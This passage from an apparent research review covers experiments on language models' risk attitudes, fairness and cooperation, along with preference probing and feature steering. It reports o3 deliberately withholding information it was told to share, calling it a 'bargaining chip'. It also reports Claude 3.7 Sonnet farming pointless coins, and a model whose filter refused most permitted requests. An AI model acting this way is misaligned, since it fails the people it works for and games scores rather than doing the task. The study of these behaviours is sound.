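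They also looked at the explanations models gave for their choices. Older models could usually calculate the average too, and rarely got it wrong, but they more often let the details of the story outweigh it. When OpenAI's models chose the option with the higher average, the share of explanations that never discussed the story rose from 35 percent for GPT-4o to 93 percent for GPT-5.6. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a model's explanation may not reflect how it chose.

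### Where the averages stop deciding

A model that maximises average tokens does not necessarily maximise average dollars. In another experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a coin toss that paid either 0.5 or 1.5 times an average amount, which they raised from $10 to $10 million. The prompt stated the average, so the models did not have to calculate it.

GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral at 10 dollars, but at 10 million dollars it would give up about 8 percent of the average payoff to avoid the toss. Over the same range, that share rose from about 5 to 15 percent for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10 to 24 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed close to risk neutral throughout.

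The subject with square-root utility from the first section would give up 6.7 percent at every stake, so that kind of curvature cannot explain the increase. A person with savings would become more cautious as the stakes grew, because a 15-dollar win hardly changes their wealth, while a 15-million-dollar win changes it substantially. The models have no savings, but they may have learned this pattern from human writing. Training them to be careful about serious consequences could also make them more cautious at higher stakes.

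The larger stated amounts changed the models' choices, even though no money was paid. If the larger amounts had only raised k, and the models had chosen by average dollars alone, their choices would have stayed the same, because multiplying all payoffs by the same number does not change which option has the higher average.

Realistic stories produced larger departures. In one, the model had to invest teachers' pensions for ten years, either at a sure return or in a fund that would return 12 or 2 percent a year with equal probability. The fund averages 7 percent, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash sometimes chose a much lower sure return and mentioned the harm a poor decade would do to the teachers. Both were close to risk neutral in most of the other stories.

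Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of the 13 stories. In one, it could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or toss a coin for 80 or 10. The toss averages 45, but in one sample answer Opus 5 took the 14. Even a subject with logarithmic utility would value the toss at about 28 decisions, so an economist would have to assume extreme risk aversion to explain the choice.

Opus 5's simpler explanation was that it did not treat autonomy as a quantity to maximise. If that is right, the experimenter's points never became the model's payoff, and the certainty equivalent, which the method treats as a measure of risk attitude, instead measures a disagreement about what is good.

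The next version, Claude Opus 5.5, often gave no answer. When the tokens were for the model itself and had no stated use, a safety filter blocked every request. In the story about autonomy, the model refused 89 percent of requests when the coin toss came first and 1 percent when the sure option came first. Mikaelson and colleagues interpret this order effect as a sign that the model was reacting to the wording rather than the decision. They left the model out of their main analysis because it refused so often.

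### Giving the tokens a use

Mikaelson and colleagues also varied whether the tokens would go to the model itself, a person or another AI system. When choosing for others, the model had to estimate what the recipient would prefer. Five of the nine models distinguished between recipients. The table gives certainty equivalents for four of those five and for GPT-5.6, which did not.

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
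|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The lower numbers for people are reasonable if the models are predicting risk-averse behavior, but the numbers are still far from the square-root subject's certainty equivalent of 5 tokens.

In another set of prompts, the tokens had consequences. Tokens for the model or another AI determined either how many extra processor cores the recipient would get or how strongly its future answers would be steered towards helpful behaviour. Tokens for a person were worth $10 each.

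Of 42 usable comparisons with the plain tokens, 20 showed a reliable change, and 18 of those were towards the sure amount. Most changes were small. Only two exceeded one token, the distance between neighbouring sure amounts, and both came from Opus 5 when the tokens determined steering. GPT-5.6 did not change its choices under any consequence.

These shifts are the best evidence in the experiment that a promised consequence can affect a model's choices, but they don't show that the promise raised k. As with the larger dollar amounts, a higher k alone would leave the choice between 10 tokens and a coin toss for 20 unchanged. Something else must have changed, such as how quickly extra tokens lose value.

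The prompts may have encouraged this caution, because they told the models that more tokens meant more cores or stronger steering but gave no exchange rate. If 20 tokens bring less than twice the benefit of 10, caution is the right choice even for a risk-neutral model. This is a failure of saliency, because the subject can't know how its choice determines the reward.

The prompts about money did give a rate. Gemini became more cautious by 0.67 tokens and Sonnet 5 by 0.25, Opus 5 hardly changed, and Kimi K3 became less cautious by 0.39. An experimenter could not have chosen a consequence that produced a particular attitude to risk in all the models.

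### Twelve risk-averse models

Four months earlier, in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had reached the apparently different conclusion that all twelve models they tested were risk averse.

Their models chose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies. The model had to answer with a single letter, A or B, without reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster summarised each model's choices with the formula

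V = μ − β · (σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in percent and σ the standard deviation. A model with β = 0 looks only at the return, and a higher β means more risk aversion.

Suppose portfolio A returns 8 percent with a standard deviation of 15, and portfolio B returns 12 percent with a standard deviation of 35. The term in brackets is 225 + 64 = 289 for A and 1,225 + 144 = 1,369 for B. The portfolios are equally good when β is 4/1,080, or about 0.0037. Qwen3-8B, with an estimated β of 0.003, should therefore tend to choose B, while GPT-4o, at 0.007, should tend to choose A. The estimates for the twelve models ranged from about 0.003 to 0.011.

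For seven of the models, Buchanan and Foster could read the scores that determine each answer's probability, so they did not have to infer preferences from repeated choices. The difference between the scores for A and B should equal κ · (V_A − V_B), where κ measures how strongly the model responds to a difference in value. One extra unit of V multiplies the odds of choosing a portfolio by about 4.4 for Gemma 4 (31B) but by only 1.04 for Llama 3.1 (8B).

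κ corresponds to k/s in the previous section's formula for random errors, so it does not directly measure the missing k, which is how much the model cares about returns. A low κ could mean that the model cares little about them or that its answers are noisy, and reading the scores does not show which.

The formula also omits some influences on the models' choices. Every model correctly preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. But when A and B were the same portfolio, most models strongly favoured one letter, so Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and averaged out the effect of position. Adding a clearly worse third option also changed the relative odds of choosing the first two.

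Differences between the two studies could account for most of their disagreement. The token gamble gives probabilities and payoffs, from which a model can calculate the average payoff. The portfolio question states the average return, which makes it even easier to pick the highest one, but it also gives a number for risk and asks which portfolio the model prefers. Financial writing often advises readers to weigh risk against return, so the question may prompt caution, as the pension story did in otherwise neutral models.

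Buchanan and Foster also used mostly older or smaller models and did not let them reason. GPT-4o, which appears in both studies, was risk averse in both. Qwen3-8B was close to risk neutral when it chose tokens for itself but risk averse in its portfolio choices. It also took the sure amount at every step in some of Mikaelson and colleagues' plain dollar gambles, so its attitude to risk seems to depend on the question even within one study.

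Neither result therefore establishes a single risk attitude for language models in general. For this reason, Mikaelson and colleagues decided against fitting a utility function to their models. They cite *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), by Yikai Wang, Xiaocheng Li and Guanting Chen, and Buchanan and Foster's paper as part of a literature that does not support a single stable utility function across models.

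### Three ways to install a risk attitude

An experimenter who needs a model with a known risk attitude can ask the model to adopt it, promise a consequence that should produce it, or train the model to have it.

The easiest method is to tell the model what to maximise. In some of Mikaelson and colleagues' stories, such as one about which crop a region should plant during a drought, a sentence telling the model to maximise the stated quantity accounted for most of the change between wordings. The drought story had left unclear whether only the harvest mattered, and the instruction made clear that it did. When the payoffs were plain tokens, recent models other than Opus 5 barely reacted to changes in wording, including sentences about maximising tokens, because they were already choosing the option with the higher average.

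An instruction could also specify a curved utility function. A model told to maximise the average square root of its tokens should prefer any sure amount above 5 to the coin toss for 20. None of the studies here tried this, but a model that can calculate an average number of tokens can probably calculate an average square root. Buchanan and Foster point out that a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so its effect lasts only while the prompt is in context.

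Vaguer instructions have less predictable effects. Wang, Yao and colleagues gave models personas, including various occupations, and found that the personas changed about 36 percent of the results they compared across several games. The changes depended on the game and the persona. An experimenter who tells a model to act as a cautious investor may get cautious choices but can't predict how cautious they will be.

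Promised consequences have worked least well. Models did not write better when offered prizes they preferred. Giving tokens a use did change models' choices, but by amounts that nobody had specified and that differed between models.

For the third method, Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) so that its choices would follow a chosen β. For each pair of portfolios in the training set, they calculated the odds that a chooser with that β would pick A over B, then changed the model's weights to bring its odds closer to those. Further penalties discouraged shortcuts, such as always favouring the first letter.

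They trained one version with a target of 0.0001, which is almost risk neutral, and another with a target of 0.0045. With the κ they later estimated for each version, the formula implies that the first should choose portfolio A, the safer one in the example above, about 2 percent of the time, and the second about 65 percent.

| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Target β | Estimated β on new menus | Standard error |
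|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | none | 0.009 | below 0.0005 |
| Nearly risk neutral | 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| More risk averse | 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

Each estimate is more than three of its reported standard errors from its target, although Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95 percent confidence intervals. The misses are still tiny in practical terms, and an experimenter who pays human subjects in lottery tickets would be very unlikely to come so close.

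Both targets were below the model's original β of about 0.009, so even the "more risk averse" version was less risk averse than the original model. The experiment does not show that the method can make a model more cautious than it already is, or make it seek risk.

Buchanan and Foster tested the trained models on portfolios the models had not seen, but kept the same format and one-letter answers. They leave open whether the trained preferences persist under longer reasoning or carry over to other kinds of decisions. This matters because recent models treated a gamble over tokens very differently from a pension fund. A researcher who fine-tunes a model on portfolios should measure its risk attitude again before using it in an auction.

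Fine-tuning resembles what Berg and colleagues hoped to do with conversion rules, which was to set a subject's attitude to risk in advance. Their method depends on human subjects following the conversion rule because they want to win the prize, whereas fine-tuning changes a model's choices directly. Fine-tuning can work even if the model doesn't want anything, so its success isn't evidence that the model does.

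### What lottery tickets would add

No study in this section paid a language model in lottery tickets for a single prize, so the following prediction is based on theory and on how the models handled tokens.

Stating payoffs in tickets instead of tokens would probably not change what a model like GPT-5.6 Sol chooses in a plain gamble. It already picks the option with the higher average number of tokens, and an option with a higher average number of tickets also gives a higher chance of winning the prize. It should pick lottery 3 from the Heidelberg menu of four lotteries whether the payoffs are described as tokens or tickets.

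Tickets might do more where such a model is cautious. In the pension story, an experimenter could convert investment returns into chances of a fully funded pension, with one fixed shortfall as the only other outcome. A poor decade would then matter only because it lowered the chance of full funding, and the harm of a very low return, which the models cited, would no longer be a reason to choose the sure option. The models might still object to gambling with teachers' pensions at all, and tickets cannot remove that motive.

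Tickets are harder for a model that does not calculate averages, because they add a second stage of chance to a problem it already handles badly. It may also treat the tickets as if they were the payoff. Suppose a model values t tokens at t^0.71, which fits GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent of about 7.6 for the 20-token toss, and applies the same formula to tickets. It would then take 8 sure tickets over a coin toss for 20, accepting an 8 percent chance of the prize when the toss offered a 10 percent chance overall.

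The Heidelberg tasks would give conflicting results for this model. It would choose lottery 3 from the menu, as a risk-neutral subject should. In the fifth row of the Holt-Laury list, it would value the safe option at about 12.7 and the risky one at about 11.7, and so wrongly choose the safe one. A researcher who used only the menu would conclude that the tickets had worked.

Curved conversion rules would make a better test because they distinguish a model that follows the rule from one that just averages the tokens. Mikaelson and colleagues' gamble would need only one more sentence, stating how the final number of tokens determines the chance of winning a prize. The toss for 20 tokens or nothing then gives a 50 percent chance of winning the prize under both of the rules below.

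| Chance of the prize | Sure amounts that separate the two | A model that averages tokens takes | A model that follows the rule takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (tokens/20)² | 11 to 14 | the sure amount | the toss |
| √(tokens/20) | 6 to 9 | the toss | the sure amount |

Under the first rule, for example, 12 sure tokens give a 36 percent chance, so the toss is better even though it averages only 10 tokens.

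A model could pass this test without caring about the prize. The argument for tickets assumes that the subject prefers the prize to the fallback. If nobody delivers either one and the model is indifferent between them, it has no reason to prefer more tickets to fewer. A model that still chose the highest chance would be treating the rule as a formula to maximise, much as if the experimenter had told it to.

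Swapping the prize and the fallback would help tell these cases apart. If a model consistently chooses one outcome over another in direct comparisons, an experimenter could make the less preferred outcome the prize. A subject that cares about the outcome should then try to win as few tickets as possible. A model that keeps collecting tickets is treating them as points to maximize.

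## Trained-in fairness and interests against assigned points

People bring a sense of fairness and habits from elsewhere to the laboratory, and a language model may similarly have tendencies from its training. Developers first train a model to predict text that people wrote, then adjust it so that people rate its answers as helpful and decent. Either step could leave a tendency, such as favouring equal shares, that competes with the points in a prompt much as a homegrown preference competes with pay.

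A model may give up points for reasons other than a trained-in motive such as fairness. It may have misread the rules, as some human subjects do. It may also have recognised a famous game and repeated what people usually do in it. This is less of a worry with human subjects because few of them have read the literature. If the model has such a motive, it should still give up points when the wording changes, and its choices should depend on who gains. If it misread the rules, it should make errors about them. If it is repeating what people usually do, it should do so less when the experimenter disguises the game.

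### Near-even splits

Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, gave ten models a version of the dictator game in which the second player can reject an offer, but the first player then keeps the whole pot. Offering nothing therefore guarantees the first player the whole pot. Two of the prompts made the model a player, one by addressing it directly and the other by telling it that it was Player A. Another asked the model to advise Player A on getting as many points as possible, and was the only prompt that stated a goal.

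The table shows the estimated share of the pot that each model offered when the prompt didn't ask for an explanation.

| Model | Advising Player A, with a points goal | Addressed directly | Told it is Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
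| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 36% | 44% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 34% | 47% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |

The prompts for the last two columns did not assign a preference, so the generous offers there do not show that an assigned preference failed. The advice is a fairer test because the models were told what Player A wanted. Half of them followed that goal and recommended giving away 6 percent or less, while the other half recommended 30 to 53 percent.

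Cook and colleagues also fitted a version of the Fehr-Schmidt formula to the offers. For eight of the nine models they could estimate, the guilt weight was between about 1.5 and 3.7. In the meta-analysis of human studies they cite, the envy and guilt weights are both between 0.4 and 0.5.

The formula predicts an even split for any guilt weight above one half, so the exact estimates depend heavily on how it treats random variation in the answers. Taken literally, a weight above 1 means that a model would destroy a dollar of its own money to be a dollar less far ahead, because the reduction in guilt would outweigh the lost dollar. Nobody offered the models that choice, though doing so would be a simple way to check the estimates.

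The researchers then disguised the game. In one version, a user has returned from Japan with yen and can sell them to an acquaintance at a discount. If the acquaintance refuses, the user exchanges the yen elsewhere at full value, so the best discount is again zero. Compared with the advice to Player A, the recommended share fell from 53 to 39 percent for OLMo 2, from 30 to 16 percent for Phi 4 Reasoning, and from 35 to 13 percent for Phi 4 Reasoning Plus. It hardly changed for Phi 4, at 52 and 53 percent.

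A fixed taste for equality would not explain the drop, since the payoffs were the same. Concern for the other person doesn't fit well either, because the discount did not differ significantly when the prompt made the buyer the user's best friend instead of an acquaintance.

The models' explanations suggest that they were recalling findings from a different game and misreading the rules of this one. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40 percent by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 percent. That finding comes from the ultimatum game, where the proposer gets nothing if the offer is refused, whereas in this game the proposer gets the whole pot. Gemma 3 offered almost nothing but made the same mistake, explaining that it was betting the other player would accept "something rather than nothing", so a selfish offer doesn't prove that a model understood the rules.

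### Changing the price of cooperation

An experimenter can tell a motive from a fixed habit by varying how much payoff a player gives up by making the kind choice. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They used three games with six sets of payoffs each and compared the model's choices with those of 112 people in an earlier experiment.

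One game was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player moves after seeing the first player's move. The table covers cases where the first player cooperated. The cost is the number of points the second player gives up by cooperating too.

| Points for defecting | Points for cooperating | Cost of cooperating | People who cooperated | GPT-4o cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 45 | 45 | 15% | 90% |
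| 90 | 55 | 35 | 20% | 100% |
| 90 | 65 | 25 | 31% | 98% |
| 80 | 65 | 15 | 29% | 100% |
| 90 | 75 | 15 | 40% | 100% |
| 80 | 75 | 5 | 50% | 98% |

People cooperated more when it meant giving up fewer points, while GPT-4o cooperated almost every time. In the prompt, each point was worth a hypothetical 50 cents. Raising this to 50 or even 5,000 dollars did not change how often GPT-4o cooperated, although at 5,000 dollars per point a cooperator in the first row gave up a hypothetical 225,000 dollars.

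Lu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is largely insensitive to incentives, but this game alone cannot establish that. They estimate GPT-4o's guilt weight at 0.61, compared with 0.24 for people. In the first row, a defector gets 90 points and the other player gets 10, a gap of 80. At GPT-4o's guilt weight, that outcome is worth 90 − 0.61 · 80 = 41.2, less than the 45 points from cooperating. The same calculation favours cooperation in every other row. Guilt also scales with the value of a point, so changing that value should not change GPT-4o's choices.

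A player who consistently and fairly strongly dislikes being ahead would therefore behave much like GPT-4o. To separate that motive from a habit of always cooperating, the experimenter would need a case where the formula predicts defection. Lowering the reward for cooperating in the first row from 45 points to 35 would create one.

GPT-4o's answers in the ultimatum game depended partly on the points it was offered. When refusing would leave it with 10 points, it accepted 96 percent of unequal offers worth 20 points but only 54 percent of those worth 15.

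Recall of how people play these games is a poor explanation for GPT-4o's high rate of cooperation, because people cooperate far less. GPT-4o also wasn't copying what it expected others to do. When the first player cooperated, GPT-4o expected 63 to 69 percent of others to do the same, well below its own rate.

Two OpenAI models trained to reason before answering, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in the same games, but they accepted unequal offers in the ultimatum game, where accepting pays more than refusing. They were probably following the payoffs, since a rule against being nice would explain the defections but not the acceptances. GPT-4o had to answer in at most 20 characters, which gave it no room to calculate.

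Telling GPT-4o that it was purely self-interested didn't make it consistently selfish. It still cooperated often, and how often it cooperated still didn't track the payoffs. Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 400 worked examples of self-interested play in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, the trained model never cooperated as second player.

Fine-tuning taught the model the right answers to one game but not a general preference for more points, so the training carried over poorly to the other games. In a trust game, where a player who receives an investment can return part of the proceeds, the trained model still returned money in 55 percent of cases. It did so more often when keeping everything was worth 90 points than when it was worth 80. In the ultimatum game, it refused every offer of 15 points, although a self-interested player would accept 15 rather than refuse and get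 10.

### Paying to punish

In *Outraged AI* by Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), models could give up points to enforce fairness between other players. An observer with 10 points watches one player divide 30 points with another, and can then give up between 0 and 9 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. In the study, 1,017 people each made 60 of these decisions, as did 1,017 simulated participants for each of four models.

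People punished more often as the division became more uneven, and less often as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment rose sharply when the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, but more inequality added little. The price generally affected the models' punishment less than people's, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded more to the price than DeepSeek-V3 did.

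The lack of real money probably does not explain the whole difference. Each point was worth 0.01 yuan to the human participants, so even the most expensive punishment cost them little more than one US cent. They were still sensitive to the price and evidently treated the points as worth keeping.

Recall is harder to rule out here than in the prisoner's dilemma. Each simulated participant had the age, gender and psychological test scores of a real participant, including a measure of how strongly that person reacts to injustice. The model may have been predicting how such a person would respond. If so, it exaggerated people's familiar tendency to punish unfairness and missed how much they care about the cost of punishing.

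Asking the models to rate their feelings about the split made them punish more. Liu and colleagues take this as causal evidence that emotion-like states guide the models' decisions. But the question also implies that feelings about the split are relevant, which could encourage punishment by itself. The result shows that the prompt affects punishment, but it doesn't identify the process inside the model.

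### Withholding free help

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) found in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* that some models didn't readily help even when they gave up nothing by helping and the instructions asked them to, which suggests that training doesn't simply make models generous.

Ten copies of the same model worked on tasks for 20 rounds. Each task needed four pieces of information, and other copies usually held most of them. Copies could request or send pieces at no cost, and senders kept the information they sent. Each finished task earned 10,000 dollars of imaginary revenue for the copy that submitted it. All ten had instructions to cooperate and maximise the whole group's revenue.

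A simple program that always asked, answered and submitted promptly completed 204 tasks on average. To find out why the models did worse, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. With automatic requests, a model had to decide whether to send what others asked for. With automatic replies, it only had to ask and submit. The table gives output as a percentage of the program's.

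| Model | Normal conditions | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information well enough but was bad at asking for it and submitting its work. The problem for o3 was sharing information. It did almost as well as the program when it received everything it asked for, but very badly when the others depended on it.

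The notes o3 wrote before acting suggest that it withheld information on purpose. In 39 percent of them it mentioned holding information back or using it as leverage, and it called one piece a "great bargaining chip". Yadav and colleagues put none of the notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 in this category, although both models occasionally used trading terms. The environment had no market, so o3 seems to have treated a shared task as a negotiation. That could be a competitive habit from training or a misreading of the situation, and the two are hard to separate when o3 describes the situation wrongly in its own notes.

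The evidence against o3-mini is weaker. Under normal conditions, it sent truthful information 95 times for every 100 requests it received. Yet automating the requests cut its output by two thirds. Extra requests shouldn't reduce output if a model keeps answering as before, so the number of messages may itself have interfered with its work. The condition with automatic replies cannot test this, because the model doesn't have to handle other agents' requests there.

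Yadav and colleagues next offered senders a bonus of 1,000 dollars per piece, a tenth of the value of a task. No one paid the bonus, but o3's output nearly tripled, from 34 tasks to about 100. In Zhou and Ackerman's writing contests, by contrast, promised prizes had no effect. The bonus may have worked because it was tied to one simple action, or because the model could infer from it which action the experimenter wanted. Stating the best policy without offering a bonus raised o3's output by 83 percent. For GPT-5-mini, the explicit policy raised output by 99 percent, compared with 75 percent for the bonus.

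The same company's reasoning models thus look selfish in the prisoner's dilemma and unhelpful in a setting where selfishness gives no reason to refuse. A model maximizing only its own points would have had no reason to prefer either sending or not sending, so the instruction should have determined its choice.

### Four rooms of letters

Interests could also compete with points. Tagliabue and Dung (2025) tested this in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their design follows studies in which animals balance competing needs. Keeling and colleagues had already adapted that approach to language models in 2024, having models trade off points against pain that was only described in the prompt.

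Tagliabue and Dung first asked each model 300 times what it would like to talk about. They then built a virtual hallway with four rooms of 20 letters each. One room held letters about the model's favourite topics, such as consciousness. The other three held coding problems, repetitive chores and criticism of the model. After a tour with previews of every letter, the model could enter rooms, read letters, or wait and think. It answered each letter it read.

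Each model completed ten sessions in each of three conditions. Sessions lasted 20 minutes for the newer models and 10 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one condition, the model explored freely. In another, it received 200 coins after its fourth letter and had to pay to enter a room: 20 coins for the favourite topics, 10 for coding or chores, and 2 for criticism. In the third, it earned coins for entering a room, with the amounts reversed: 20 for criticism and 2 for the favourite topics.

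| Average letters read per session | Free exploration | Entry fees | Entry rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4: favourite topics | 4.6 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Opus 4: criticism | 2.0 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4: favourite topics | 9.8 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Sonnet 4: criticism | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet: favourite topics | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet: criticism | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.8 |

When no coins were involved, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly favoured the letters about their own topics, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet read about equally from every room. Tagliabue and Dung see the newer models' choices as a sign of real preferences, because they matched what the models said they liked. The researchers also find it notable that Opus 4 kept reading its favourite letters when entering that room cost ten times as much as entering the room with criticism.

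But that price was close to zero in practice. The coins could only buy entry to rooms, and a single fee of 20 coins let a model stay and read all 20 of its favourite letters. In the eight fee sessions with a recorded balance, Opus 4 finished with an average of 154 of its 200 coins. Leftover coins were useless, so a model that understood the rules had little reason to save them. Persisting despite the fee is therefore weak evidence of how strong the interest was.

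Sonnet 4's move away from its favourite room is therefore the stranger result. Sonnet 4 misinterpreted the fee, which covered a whole stay, and this explains at least part of the move. Opus 4 also made mistakes with the coins, and sometimes acted as if it had none left after being told its balance.

The coins in the reward condition bought nothing, and the experimenters never said what they were for. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still collected an average of 1,150 per session, mostly by walking in and out of the criticism room without reading. Each visit earned 20 coins, so that average equals more than 50 entries in ten minutes. Two Sonnet 4 sessions ended with around 1,000 coins, while Opus 4 averaged about 110.

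An economist would expect such coins to have no influence on behaviour. The models probably interpreted the rising number as a score. The prompt said only that they were agents reading letters, so they could reasonably guess that the task was to increase the number. Claude 3.7 Sonnet later described its behaviour as learning to "optimize for specific goals".

Boredom, or its nearest equivalent, may also have contributed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually concluded within a few minutes, wrongly, that it had read every letter, and it went on collecting coins. While it believed this, collecting coins didn't compete with its interests. Human traders likewise bought overpriced assets partly because the experiment gave them little else to do.

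In one session, Opus 4 stopped in the hallway and resolved not to give in to collecting coins. In several others, it criticised itself for spending time where the pay was. It also described the critical letters as a source of insight, so the room meant to be unpleasant may have appealed to it.

These sessions can't show how many coins an interest is worth to a model. A model could collect coins in one room and then read in another, so it gave up only time. Each condition also used a single set of prices, and the first four letters of every session came before any coins. To measure an interest's value in coins, the experimenter would have to make the model choose one option or the other, give the coins a stated use, and vary the reward until the model switched.

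### How much depends on the measurement

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B as well as its choices. By default, the model gave away 46 percent of its money in a dictator game, compared with an average of about 28 percent for humans.

Zhang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity under a prompt that called it a "generous" decision maker and one that called it "selfish". They used a sparse autoencoder to separate that activity into features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas such as splitting equally, and selected the 2,048 features that differed most consistently between the two prompts. Then they kept the generous prompt but gave some of the selected features the values they had under the selfish one. Changing the 328 selected features that were most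 active in reasoning tasks lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with only 0.6 points for an equally large random set of the other selected features.

The researchers also combined the differences into a single adjustment that they could apply without calling the model generous or selfish. Depending on its direction, the adjustment moved gifts towards an even split or towards zero. It had similar effects in other games. In a trust game, the model normally invested 16 percent of its money, but it invested 43 percent when pushed towards generosity and 3 percent when pushed towards selfishness. Answers to three arithmetic puzzles hardly changed, so the adjustment was not just raising or lowering every number the model gave.

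This is evidence that the model doesn't merely store a separate answer for each famous game, since some features inside it affect sharing in several games at once. But Zhang and colleagues found those features by using the words "generous" and "selfish", so they may represent how a character with that description behaves. Using the features to make a model more generous also doesn't show that they produced its generosity in the first place.

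The model's unadjusted choices weaken the case for a general motive. It gave away 46 percent of its money when it could get nothing back, but invested only 16 percent when the other player might return more. A generous player should be at least as willing to hand over money in the second case, unless it misunderstood the game. The model may well have misunderstood, because Zhang and colleagues read the amounts from the probabilities of its next word instead of letting it reason first.

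Tagliabue and Dung found that small changes of format can alter what models report about themselves. They gave models a 42-item well-being questionnaire, adapted from one for people and scored from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 178. Requiring it to answer in a block of computer code raised the average to 204, and telling it to dislike cats raised it to 195. Answers under any one format were fairly consistent with each other, so the scores weren't random, but they depended on features of the prompt unrelated to well-being.

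The interests behind the four rooms had a similar weakness, because they varied with the question. When Tagliabue and Dung invited Opus 4 to talk about anything it liked, its most frequent theme was liminal spaces, and consciousness was not among the top ten. When they asked what it would *most* like to discuss, consciousness came first or second, depending on the wording. They based the favourite letters on both kinds of answer. Opus 4 still read more of those letters than of any other kind in eight of its ten free sessions, which is better evidence of an interest than either answer alone.
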